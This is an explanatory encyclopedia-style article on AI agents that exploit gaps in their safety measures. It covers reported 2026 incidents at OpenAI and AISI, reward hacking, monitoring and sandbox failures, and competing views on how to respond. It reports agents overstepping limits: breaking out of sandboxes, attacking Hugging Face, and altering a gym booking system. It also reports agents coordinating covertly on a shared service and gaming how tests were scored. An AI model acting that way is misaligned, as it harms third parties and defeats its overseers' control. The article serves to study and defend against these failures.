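# Risks from AI agents that exploit gaps in their safety measures

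## AI agents, safety measures and the gaps in them

An AI agent is an AI model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a mail account or a command line, that takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Companies use agents to write software, file expenses and test computer systems for weaknesses. A bad step can delete a file or open somebody else's database, so the people who run agents put safety measures around them. Safety measures are anything intended to keep an agent within bounds, including training, instructions, permissions, isolation, monitoring, human review and incident response. A gap exists where a measure is missing, faulty or switched off, or where nobody acts on its warnings.

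In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had gone through gaps in their safety measures and reached real companies or real people. An agent exploits a gap when it uses the gap to achieve its goal by a route its operators did not allow. The term does not imply malice or consciousness. People disagree about how to respond to these cases, largely because they think about gaps differently.

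### How an agent works

The word "agent" had no settled meaning in computing for a long time. By September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison thought that people who build AI software had converged on defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In each turn of the loop, the model writes out some reasoning, known as its chain of thought, and picks an action. A tool carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then reasons again.

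*Trustworthy agents in practice*, an April 2026 explainer from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, illustrates the agent loop with a batch of travel receipts. The agent reads each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, sorts the expense and submits it through the employer's system. The system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. An ordinary script would stop with an error, but the agent treats the rejection as another result, works out that it lacks the employer's rules, and may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again.

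An agent faced with a hotel bill above its spending cap could ask for approval. It could also split the bill into two charges, each under the cap, which would probably get the money paid sooner. Agents are useful because they find ways around obstacles, but the same ability leads them to workarounds that their operators would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around it), the tools, and the environment it runs in. A weakness in any one can undo safety work on the others. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) maps 262 papers on how to check that agents behave acceptably. It argues that failures often arise from interactions among the planner, memory, tools, users and other agents, so good test results for each part are weak evidence about the whole. Only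 14 of the papers focused mainly on change over time, although an agent that passed its tests in March may have different data, memory and software by June.

### Safety measures and where they fail

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies abroad, lists five kinds of risk from agents: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. It advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, under strict privilege controls and continuous monitoring. The incidents of 2026 showed gaps in nearly every measure of this kind.

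Training is the first safety measure, since it shapes a model's tendencies before anyone gives it a task. Anthropic, for instance, puts Claude in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing to ask. Gaps remain where the model later meets situations that training did not prepare it for. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that its agents did not reliably distrust instructions from other agents who had no authority to give them.

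An agent's instructions can be wrong or incomplete. In July 2026 AISI set seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, and in 10 of the 122 runs agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes this partly to the prompt. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. The testers had also left out any instruction against deceiving people or misusing the open internet, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed one. But some agents overstepped even in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

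OpenAI's technical report on the July incident (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent that used an excessive permission during training. Its task was to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular time stamp, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent's browser had full administrator rights over the machine, far more than the task required, and the agent used them to change the time stamp.

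Isolating an agent usually means running it in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems. OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox, but many sandboxes used the same login to get software packages from one shared service, which was connected to the internet. From May 2026, agents left notes for one another on that service, even though the barriers between their sandboxes were intact.

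The simplest way for monitoring to fail is for nobody to turn it on. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' chains of thought, and used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the tests behind the July incident. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AISI had only general security monitoring, which caught odd network traffic after the fact. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said "You just don't test without monitoring" and called this the one failure the summer's incidents had in common.

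Human review becomes less effective with repetition. Anthropic notes that users sometimes stop paying attention to approval requests when a task needs dozens of them. But human review can also be the safeguard that works. In the worst of AISI's runs, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it.

Staff can also investigate an alert and let the activity continue. On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the package service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' activity knocked the service offline. According to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response still did not understand the message board's significance by then, although an internal team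 had seen agents using it in late May.

The standard remedy is defence in depth, the use of several independent safety measures so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. OpenAI recommends it, as does the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to a summary by the German research centre DFKI. The benefit depends heavily on the measures being independent. Two measures that each miss one dangerous action in ten will both miss about one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but one in ten if the same flaws cause both to miss. OpenAI's many sandboxes were closer to the second case because they shared a single package service. The one-in-a-hundred figure also assumes that failures coincide by chance, which is no longer true once an agent tries one measure after another until it gets through.

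### Three ways from a gap to harm

Suppose somebody at a company leaves the password to the customer database in a shared folder.

An agent that sends a supplier the contents of a folder every Monday will also send any password stored there. This is an accidental failure, in which an agent causes harm because its ordinary work runs into a gap by chance, without anything searching for it. How soon this happens depends on how often routine work uses that folder, and it may never happen.

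In the second case, an employee with a grudge tells an agent to get into the customer database and copy what it finds. The agent searches, finds the password and copies the data. This is misuse, because a person directed the system to do the harm. Prompt injection is also misuse, although the person to blame is less directly involved. An outsider hides instructions in an email or a web page, and an agent working for an innocent user reads and follows them.

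A manager asks an agent for a report on customer complaints by Friday but forgets to give it access to the database. When the agent cannot open the database, it looks for another way in, finds the password, logs in and delivers the report on time. Nobody asked it to break in, and the manager may not learn that it did. This is exploitation by the agent. It resembles misuse in that it involves a search for a way past a safety measure, and accidental failure in that no person wanted the break-in.

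All three stories involve the same gap, and deleting the password would have prevented each of them. The stories differ in what happens next. The Monday agent keeps sending folders and the employee can lose his job, but the agent that has to write the report still has a deadline and no access to the database.

AI agents also exploit gaps in more ordinary settings than hacking tests. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant whose user wanted a place in a class at an Australian gym. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

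### Reward hacking and the boat race

Machine-learning researchers knew about this pattern long before agents had email accounts. They call it reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. It happens most easily in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score.

The best-known case dates from 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would be a good enough stand-in for racing well. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes how the agent found a lagoon where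 it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to their reappearance. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, even though it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way.

The agent had not malfunctioned when it circled. Google DeepMind (2020) explained that rewards for intermediate steps, added to make learning easier, can change which behaviour is best, and that in this game they made circling better than racing. Rewards that DeepMind calls potential-based avoid this problem. Roughly, the agent gains points as it moves forward along the course and loses the same points when it moves back, so a full circle earns nothing.

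The boat circled because training strengthened whatever scored well, and circling scored well. Malice played no part in it. In August 2026, OpenAI cited the boat as an early example of the same behaviour in its account of the Hugging Face incident. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made the same connection when she spoke to Scientific American about the AISI tests.

The comparison has limits, because the boat could only steer and it settled on its lagoon over the course of training. A modern agent can find a new shortcut in the middle of a single task, can reach the internet if a gap lets it out, and can state the relevant rule before breaking it. One OpenAI agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original instead. Its chain of thought included the lines "We exfiltrated package, but allowed? We just need solve.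 Fine." Unlike the boat, the agent considered whether its shortcut was allowed, but these lines show no wish to hurt anyone. A gap offered the shortest way to finish the task, and the agent's doubt about permission wasn't enough to stop it.

### Why tests run with safety measures switched off

Many of the known cases come from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and evaluators often switch off some safety measures on purpose. Commercial models come with classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests such as help with a cyberattack. If a classifier blocks a test question, a low score could mean either that the model cannot hack or only that the filter worked. Anyone deciding how strong the filter must be needs to know which. OpenAI therefore runs its hacking tests without the filters its customers get, and uses the results to design the safeguards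 for release. AISI also tested without such filters in July and allowed internet access, reasoning that a capable human attacker would have it.

This reasoning justifies removing only some of the safeguards that the evaluators switched off or left out. A filter that refuses the task ruins the measurement, but a monitor that alerts a human doesn't interfere until the human steps in. A network rule that lets an agent download tools and reach nothing else doesn't interfere either. AISI has since said that it will add both kinds of control to its hacking tests. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

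A test with the filters off shows what agents can do when little restricts them. It is a poor guide to how often agents do such things in ordinary use, which AISI said it could not yet estimate.

### An accident or a route

The largest case so far began in one of these tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on a set of hacking problems, some of them probably impossible, when they escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from two outside safety organisations, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

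Organisations that run agents have more known gaps than they have time to close, so they must estimate the risk of leaving each one open. That estimate depends on whether they treat the gap as a possible accident or as a route that agents will search for. If they treat a password left in a shared folder as a possible accident, the expected harm is the damage it could do multiplied by the chance that someone or something finds it during routine work, and a busy team might reasonably leave it until next month. If agents are searching, that chance depends on how many are looking and for how long, and it can approach certainty. Some researchers forecast rogue deployments, in which a set of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. The distinction would matter even more if agents ever managed one.

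There are three views on how to respond to these gaps. The first is that operators should treat every gap the way security engineers treat a hole in a network, and assume an attacker will find it. The second is that the incidents are ordinary engineering failures, caused by permissive tests that nobody watched, and that engineers should fix them like any other fault. People who hold the third view accept that agents will search for gaps but doubt that anyone can close every gap in time, so they conclude that either the agents or the pace of their development must change.

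## The view that every gap should be treated as if an attacker will find it

Security engineers have long distinguished between faults that happen by chance and faults that somebody goes looking for. The best-known account of the difference is *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), by the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham. The paper is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of coded messages that let a cash machine or a satellite TV decoder check whom it is dealing with. A protocol has perhaps two to five messages and ought to be easy to get right, but experts kept publishing protocols with serious errors that nobody noticed for years. One flaw in a 1982 protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and another, in a protocol Needham had helped to design, went unnoticed for seventeen.

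Anderson and Needham blamed an opponent who can alter messages at will. They called a network controlled by such an opponent Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Most programmers work on Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, noted that programmers have plenty of research to draw on when they want software to survive random errors, but making it survive an intelligent opponent who keeps trying is a different job.

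One of Anderson and Needham's examples is a prepayment electricity meter. Customers bought credit in a shop and carried it home on a token. The designers had protected the amount of credit but not the tariff, so a forged token with a very low tariff could keep a meter running almost for ever. Accidental damage would almost never produce such a token, because a scrambled token is much more likely to be unreadable than to offer nearly free electricity. A manufacturer could test the meter with a million randomly damaged tokens, find no problem, and still not know whether a thief could cheat it.

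*AI safety mindset*, an essay on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes the difference in terms of logic. A bridge builder needs a design that stands up, while a security engineer needs a design that defeats every attack the opponent can think of. Having to defeat every attack makes the design harder to find and harder to confirm. A thousand failed attacks are good evidence that a design is secure, but the next attack may be one nobody has tried.

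People who want operators to treat every gap as a target think that agents now belong on the "for every" side of this line.

### What OpenAI and AISI concluded

OpenAI came to a similar conclusion after the July incident, warning in the security chapter of its technical report that groups of agents find software flaws and misconfigurations "with machine speed and comprehensiveness". This speed leaves defenders less time to react. Once the agents could run commands on one part of Hugging Face's production system, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several clusters of machines.

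Agents are also thorough, so securing most of an environment gives an operator little protection. According to OpenAI, agents may find and abuse a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment. Human thieves already worked this way to some extent. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banks and utility meters in which most real security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management rather than breaking the codes. But a human intruder has limited attention and needs sleep. OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that an attack needs continuous human direction or proceeds one step at a time.

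Agents can also combine stolen passwords, excessive permissions and software flaws into attack routes that nobody would notice by assessing each weakness separately. Security engineers have long worried about this. The computer scientist Ed Felten, quoted in *Designing with harmless failures in mind* (McGee, 2008), warned that a clever adversary can combine seemingly harmless failures to cause serious trouble. His example was companies that sent emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, presumably thinking that any replies would vanish. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq.

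Agents built their message board on OpenAI's package service without exploiting any software flaw. They used the ability to leave a stray file there, which looks about as harmless as a reply to donotreply.com.

However, two chapters of OpenAI's report treat the incident differently. The security chapter mostly warns about outside attackers who will copy what the agents did. The alignment chapter calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of events, much as an engineer would describe a failure on Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by chance. Both can be true, since an agent searching for gaps can cause some of those rare events itself.

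AISI moved in the same direction within a year. When it released its software for isolating agents, described in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025), it was mainly concerned that agents might damage infrastructure by accident. It regarded deliberate attacks by misaligned models on their own sandboxes as a matter for research. After its own incident in July 2026, AISI wrote that evaluators should assume a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

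The agents in the July runs did not try to break out of AISI's sandbox, but the runs still support the principle, because AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance, and no technical barrier, had stopped an agent from succeeding. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a separate experiment that bears more directly on containment. An agent used minor leaks to learn about its environment in detail, and did so again after each round of hardening. The researchers had told the agent to find out as much as it could, so the result is evidence of its ability but not of its inclination.

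### Designing for a capable opponent

Designing for an opponent starts with defence in depth. For each security objective, OpenAI wants some controls that prevent an intrusion, others that detect it and others that limit the damage. For a customer database, that could mean keeping the password out of shared folders, accepting logins only from certain machines, and raising an alarm when anyone copies records in bulk. An agent that found the password would still need access to one of those machines, and copying the records in bulk would raise the alarm.

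Least privilege, the rule that an agent should have only the access its task requires, limits what an agent can do if it finds a gap. An agent that writes a weekly summary of complaints needs to read the complaints, but it does not need to read payment details or delete anything. If it is unable to do those things, its operators do not have to predict whether it would do them.

Tests have to be repeated because the system keeps changing. OpenAI notes that gaps often appear through several unrelated changes over days or weeks, or because an engineer alters something that seemed to have nothing to do with security. It recommends that organisations continually use their own agents to attack their defences. A yearly inspection could leave a new gap open to attack for months.

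The most demanding requirement is that no safety measure besides training should depend on the agent behaving well. Training still matters, though. The Arbital essay strongly favours security thinking, but it holds that the first line of defence should be an AI that does not want to cause harm, with other measures as a precaution in case that fails. Engineers should design those measures as though it had failed, since a measure that works only when the agent is well behaved adds no protection.

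Anderson and Needham would add that designers should state their goals and assumptions explicitly. If AISI's testers had written down what they were relying on alignment training to do, and asked what would happen if it failed, they might have spotted the gap in their prompt before the agents did.

### Opponents without malice

One objection to this view is that its talk of Satan and attackers assumes the agent is malicious, and the evidence for malice is poor. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account of the break-in, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI and AISI both concluded that their agents were trying to complete their tasks. AISI's technical paper, as Willison quotes it, leaves open how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

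Attributing human motives to agents can also mislead an investigation. The security consultant Adam Shostack, in *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*, objected to news reports that an agent had left notes for "future versions of itself". He thought the notes could just as well have been reminders, left by a model that can keep only a limited amount of text in view. OpenAI's later review of its training runs found that agents often wrote notes in shared systems as a memory aid, and that other agents that came across the notes sometimes inferred that they were not alone.

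But the argument for security thinking rests on the agent's search for better options, which doesn't require malice. The Arbital essay illustrates this with AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that does whatever will maximise a reward signal. Hutter pictured the programmers controlling the signal and using it to teach the agent. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal from them. AIXI would have this incentive without any grudge against the programmers.

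In a useful criticism on the *AI safety mindset* page, one commenter wanted two claims kept apart. It is easy to defend the cautious assumption that a system built to maximise something may do it very well, but much more speculative to assume that any impressive training run may produce a malicious superintelligence. The case for treating every gap as if an attacker will find it needs only the first claim. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that learning systems call for security thinking whether or not they are working against anyone.

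In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) compares the agents to genies. After reading the prompt that AISI published, he thought the models had found loopholes in the rules more than they had broken them. By this analogy, anyone who writes rules for an agent has to read each sentence as a hostile lawyer would, even if the agent is friendly.

Agents differ from attackers in two ways. An agent trying to get the answer to a test has no reason to choose the worst moment or do the most damage, and it may stop once it has the answer. The comparison with an attacker is therefore a better guide to whether an agent will find a gap than to what it will do afterwards. Agents also respond to instructions, which attackers don't. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the software and instructions it uses in its commercial products could cut its models' tendency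 to attack infrastructure outside the task by a factor of more than 100. Good instructions are therefore well worth having, but a company that runs millions of agents would still have to plan for the cases that remain.

### Setting priorities against an opponent

A security team may know of 400 gaps and have time to close only 40. Two papers on defence against terrorism suggest that the team can still choose which to close even if it treats every gap as a target, but that it should choose differently than it would against accidents.

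In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out the best way to divide a limited budget among several sites. A defender facing chance events should concentrate spending on the sites where it has the greatest effect, while one facing a strategic opponent should spread it to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites.

Suppose that a breach could cost a company £10 million at system A, £8 million at B and £3 million at C, and that its budget can remove £4 million of potential damage in total. If accidents are most likely at A, the company should spend the whole budget there to guard against them. An attacker would then target B and do £8 million of damage. If the company instead removes £3 million of potential damage at A and £1 million at B, the worst case falls to £7 million. It spends nothing on C in either case, so preparing for an attacker here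 does not require protecting every system.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, consider an attacker who can look into his options before choosing. Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has 60 per cent, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts either toll to 200,000. A conventional risk assessment predicts that the attacker will choose B and puts the whole budget there. But if he can discover in advance whether B would work, then four times in ten he will learn that it wouldn't and turn to A, which is undefended. Brown and Cox's figures give these expected deaths:

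| What the attacker can discover first | Guard heavily against B | Guard lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work (he prefers A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Guarding against both is the worse choice if the attacker knows nothing, but it ensures that the expected toll never exceeds 144,000. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of choice, the one with the smallest maximum expected loss, when defenders cannot tell what an attacker will learn. Their attacker, like an agent and unlike a storm, cares only about succeeding and investigates before he commits himself.

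In practice, this view means a team with 400 gaps would rank them more by what an agent could reach through each one than by guesses about which it will notice. AISI's 2025 toolkit lets evaluators match isolation to the risk of each test by deciding separately which tools the model may use, how strictly to isolate it from the host machine, and which networks it can reach. The Arbital essay likewise accepts that the developer of a word processor, unlike the builder of a space probe, can wait for customers to complain about an unusual bug.

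This ranking is less reliable when weaknesses can be combined. A gap that is harmless by itself will rank at the bottom, but it may be the missing step in a route to the customer database, and nobody can list every such route in advance. Teams can fix the gaps that are easy to fix without waiting for proof that they matter, as Felten advised for harmless failures, and put independent barriers close to whatever would be most damaging to lose. Some of the 360 gaps left open will still matter more than anyone thought.

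## The view that the incidents are ordinary failures of engineering

Heidy Khlaaf thinks it is a mistake to explain the incidents by focusing on the agents' pursuit of gaps. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, once worked as a safety engineer at OpenAI, and has audited nuclear power plants. In an interview for PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she argued that OpenAI had neglected "very basic engineering practices" that would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The company built agents that could attack computer systems, gave them a task they could not complete, put them in an insecure environment and did not monitor them.

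Much of OpenAI's account supports Khlaaf's view, including the unused monitors, the shared login and the test that continued after the June alert. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the incident "should never have occurred". Khlaaf doesn't think that is good enough from a company that can afford the best security engineers. She said a lone researcher would be in a lot of trouble if they had built a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and let it escape from a flimsy sandbox.

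Khlaaf also thinks that talk of autonomy benefits OpenAI, because the company looks less to blame and its product looks more powerful if the agents decided to escape. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, quotes Timnit Gebru, the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called the company's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". But Gebru's complaint was that OpenAI had made the break-in sound less serious by calling its dealings with the victim a partnership.

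The message board is harder to explain as plain carelessness, because agents on it divided up the work and sometimes sacrificed their own chances for the group. Khlaaf replies that AI companies openly advertise that they train agents to collaborate. She also thinks the messages resemble hackers' forums from the early 2000s, and wants investigators to examine the training data and rewards before anyone infers intent. OpenAI's account partly supports her. The company had trained the main model to work with other agents, and believes the unauthorised communication grew out of that kind of training. Outsiders can't easily check her idea about old forums, because OpenAI redacted some of what METR wrote about the model's training.

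### Systems built to hack

Melanie Mitchell, who traced the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that calling this "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind it, and she worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. The writer Cal Newport also points to human decisions. He argues in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* that such systems are meant to get round internet restrictions and break into servers, and that the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness.

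Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into HuggingFace* quotes Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, who blames the design of the test. He says people measured success by whether the model reached an objective, relaxed some of the usual controls, and underestimated how well it would find an unexpected route.

Ciaran Martin, the former British cyber security chief, objects to grouping the incidents together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment. Anthropic and Meta had accidentally connected tests to the internet, and Meta's model then exploited a vulnerability at another company. AISI allowed internet access on purpose, so a stronger sandbox would not have helped it. These problems need different fixes. The only failure Martin found in all of the incidents was a lack of monitoring, which is a fault in how people ran the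 tests.

### The quarrel over "going rogue"

In Scientific American's article *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said the agent had done what it was asked and had cheated, but had "not gone rogue." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, called it "definitely rogue" in the sense that it did something clearly unintended. They hardly disagree about what happened, but Woodward seems to reserve the word for a system that runs amok, while Hobbhahn also applies it to one that acts far outside what its makers intended.

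*On the Loose* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, offers support for both sides. It calls the incident an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", because the agents reached another company's network without any human's knowledge or approval. It adds that the models themselves never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could always have shut them down.

The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) cautions that complex, coordinated behaviour doesn't require loyalty or a fear of death. A scientist could describe a viral infection in similar terms. The word "rogue" matters mostly because it affects whom people blame. When an employee goes rogue, people tend to see the employer as a victim, and Khlaaf does not think OpenAI was a victim.

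### Normal accidents

Some accidents have no obvious culprit. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of them in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his conclusion about that accident: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Four things went wrong, three of which had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made matters worse, and more than half of the core melted.

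Perrow thought that two properties make a system prone to such accidents. One is complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily understand. The other is tight coupling, meaning there is so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can stand in for an absent lecturer. A dam is tightly coupled, but people can understand how it fails. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow concluded that such a system will eventually have a serious accident even if everybody does their job. He called the accident "normal" because it is built into the system, however rare it is.

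Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies the theory to the July incident and compares it with the Morris worm of 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program to measure the size of the early internet, but a bug made it spread so fast that it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Administrators who happened to know one another improvised a defence. The scare led to a permanent emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, which began with four part-time workers. A wider network of such teams took more than a decade to build.

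The essay concludes that such accidents are inevitable, and almost welcome when they do little damage and investigators can work out what happened. It recommends building the capacity to respond to escaped agents, and warns against banning whole categories of experiment. Perrow was much gloomier, and thought that society should redesign, shrink or abandon the systems with the greatest potential for catastrophe. The foundation replies that society may decide that an occasional accident costs less than rebuilding the technology, and that failures teach people how to prevent the next one.

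Khlaaf and the foundation both play down the agents' autonomy, but they disagree about whether the accident was inevitable. In the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow separates system accidents, in which nobody did anything seriously wrong, from the far more common preventable accidents in which a component fails. He put Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal among the preventable ones because designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes.

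By that standard, the July incident began like a system accident. Agents left notes as a memory aid, other agents had learned to collaborate, and a shared package service connected them. None of these things looked dangerous on its own. But agents were still using the service as a message board weeks after one OpenAI team had noticed activity there. That looks much more like a preventable accident, so Khlaaf has the stronger argument.

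Engineers have also challenged Perrow's pessimism. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that he considered only one way of making a system safer, adding backups and protective devices. They agree that these can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in a Michigan reactor broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Defence in depth can backfire in the same way when it means piling up safety measures.

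But designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or separate its parts. Air traffic control is safe largely because it divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft well apart, so there is time to correct a mistake. Designers also don't have to foresee every cause of failure. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing why the ship might sink. Similarly, after the incident OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes, which stopped agents from meeting there without OpenAI having to predict what they would try next.

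### Good practice, liability and audits

If the incidents were engineering failures, most of the remedies already exist. Operators should monitor their tests, limit what agents can reach and keep dangerous experiments off any network that leads outside. OpenAI says that such security fundamentals "remain as vital as ever" and that groups of agents don't change the rules of computer intrusion. Khlaaf also sees no need for a new category of risk and calls the failures negligence. A system can run out of control without being superintelligent, as the nuclear reactor at Chernobyl did.

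Martin wants clearer civil liability, so that whoever runs an agent is legally responsible for what it does. He is wary of passing new laws after every incident. Perrow also favoured making accidents expensive for the people who run risky systems, because operators take more risks when the public bears the cost.

Khlaaf would go further and have governments require audits, as they do in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Companies would not choose their auditors or decide what the auditors see. She criticises METR's investigation on both counts, and for reaching conclusions about the agents without OpenAI's system logs. METR did have more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and it took no payment. But its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards from the investigation, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR acknowledges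 that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The public still depends mainly on OpenAI and its hired advisers to learn why the safeguards failed, which is the question that matters most to Khlaaf.

### Unknown flaws and clear instructions

Good practice would not have closed every gap the agents used. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. They found more unknown flaws at Hugging Face. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that some security researchers thought the attack was loud, relied on old techniques and should have been stopped. But old techniques can still work on new flaws, which engineers cannot patch until somebody finds them.

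Khlaaf's best answer is monitoring, which can catch an intruder even if nobody knows how it got in. OpenAI's estimate that its current monitors would have given more than a day's warning strongly supports her. However, an alarm helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff had let the agents carry on after the alarm in June. Basic practice would probably have prevented the break-in, but Khlaaf's use of the word "perfectly" made her claim stronger than that.

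The agents' instructions are a bigger problem for this view. Khlaaf describes their goals as ambiguous, but METR found that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. Agents discussed this rule at length and went to great trouble to get round it. One reasoned that its task did not cover Hugging Face and that it should do no unauthorised harm to real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Mitchell's remark explains why the agents were able and inclined to hack something, but not why they hacked a company unrelated to their task.

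Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that in some sense the AI was only doing what it was told, but argues that people who play the incident down for this reason miss the point. Hobbhahn adds that AI companies have multibillion-dollar incentives to stop their models from behaving this way but still haven't managed to. If ordinary engineering could fix the problem, he would expect someone to have fixed it by now.

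AISI's results also suggest that the outcome depended on the model as well as on the people who set up the test. Of the 19 actions outside the permitted scope, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The other five models took none, perhaps only because they were less capable, but that would still be a difference between the models.

"Known good practice" also changes over time. Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's test was "totally normal" and that people had run similar ones for years. But the models had become more powerful. Testers who followed their field's usual practice could therefore have had too little protection. To know that they needed more, they would have had to expect agents to look for a way out.

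### Blame and prediction

None of these replies excuses OpenAI. The view is right that an operator who leaves a gap in its safety measures is responsible for what its agent does as a result, even if the agent tends to look for gaps. It is also right that operators should begin with routine precautions, because those would have prevented or shortened much of what happened in 2026.

But the owner still needs to know about the habit, and here the comparison with industrial accidents is misleading, because an agent that is missing one step in a route can keep looking for it. Perrow noticed that catastrophes are rare because so many conditions have to coincide, and in a gas leak they coincide only by chance. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly but were not, because the wind, the time of day or the distance from people's homes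 was different.

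## The view that gaps cannot all be closed, so the agents or the pace must change

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind METR's investigation of the July incident, called it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. A company that hardens its sandboxes now will have much more capable agents in six months, and if those agents have the same motives as the ones in July, they will try just as hard to find gaps.

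People who share this view mostly accept the precautions that security engineers recommend. They doubt that precautions can be the main answer.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

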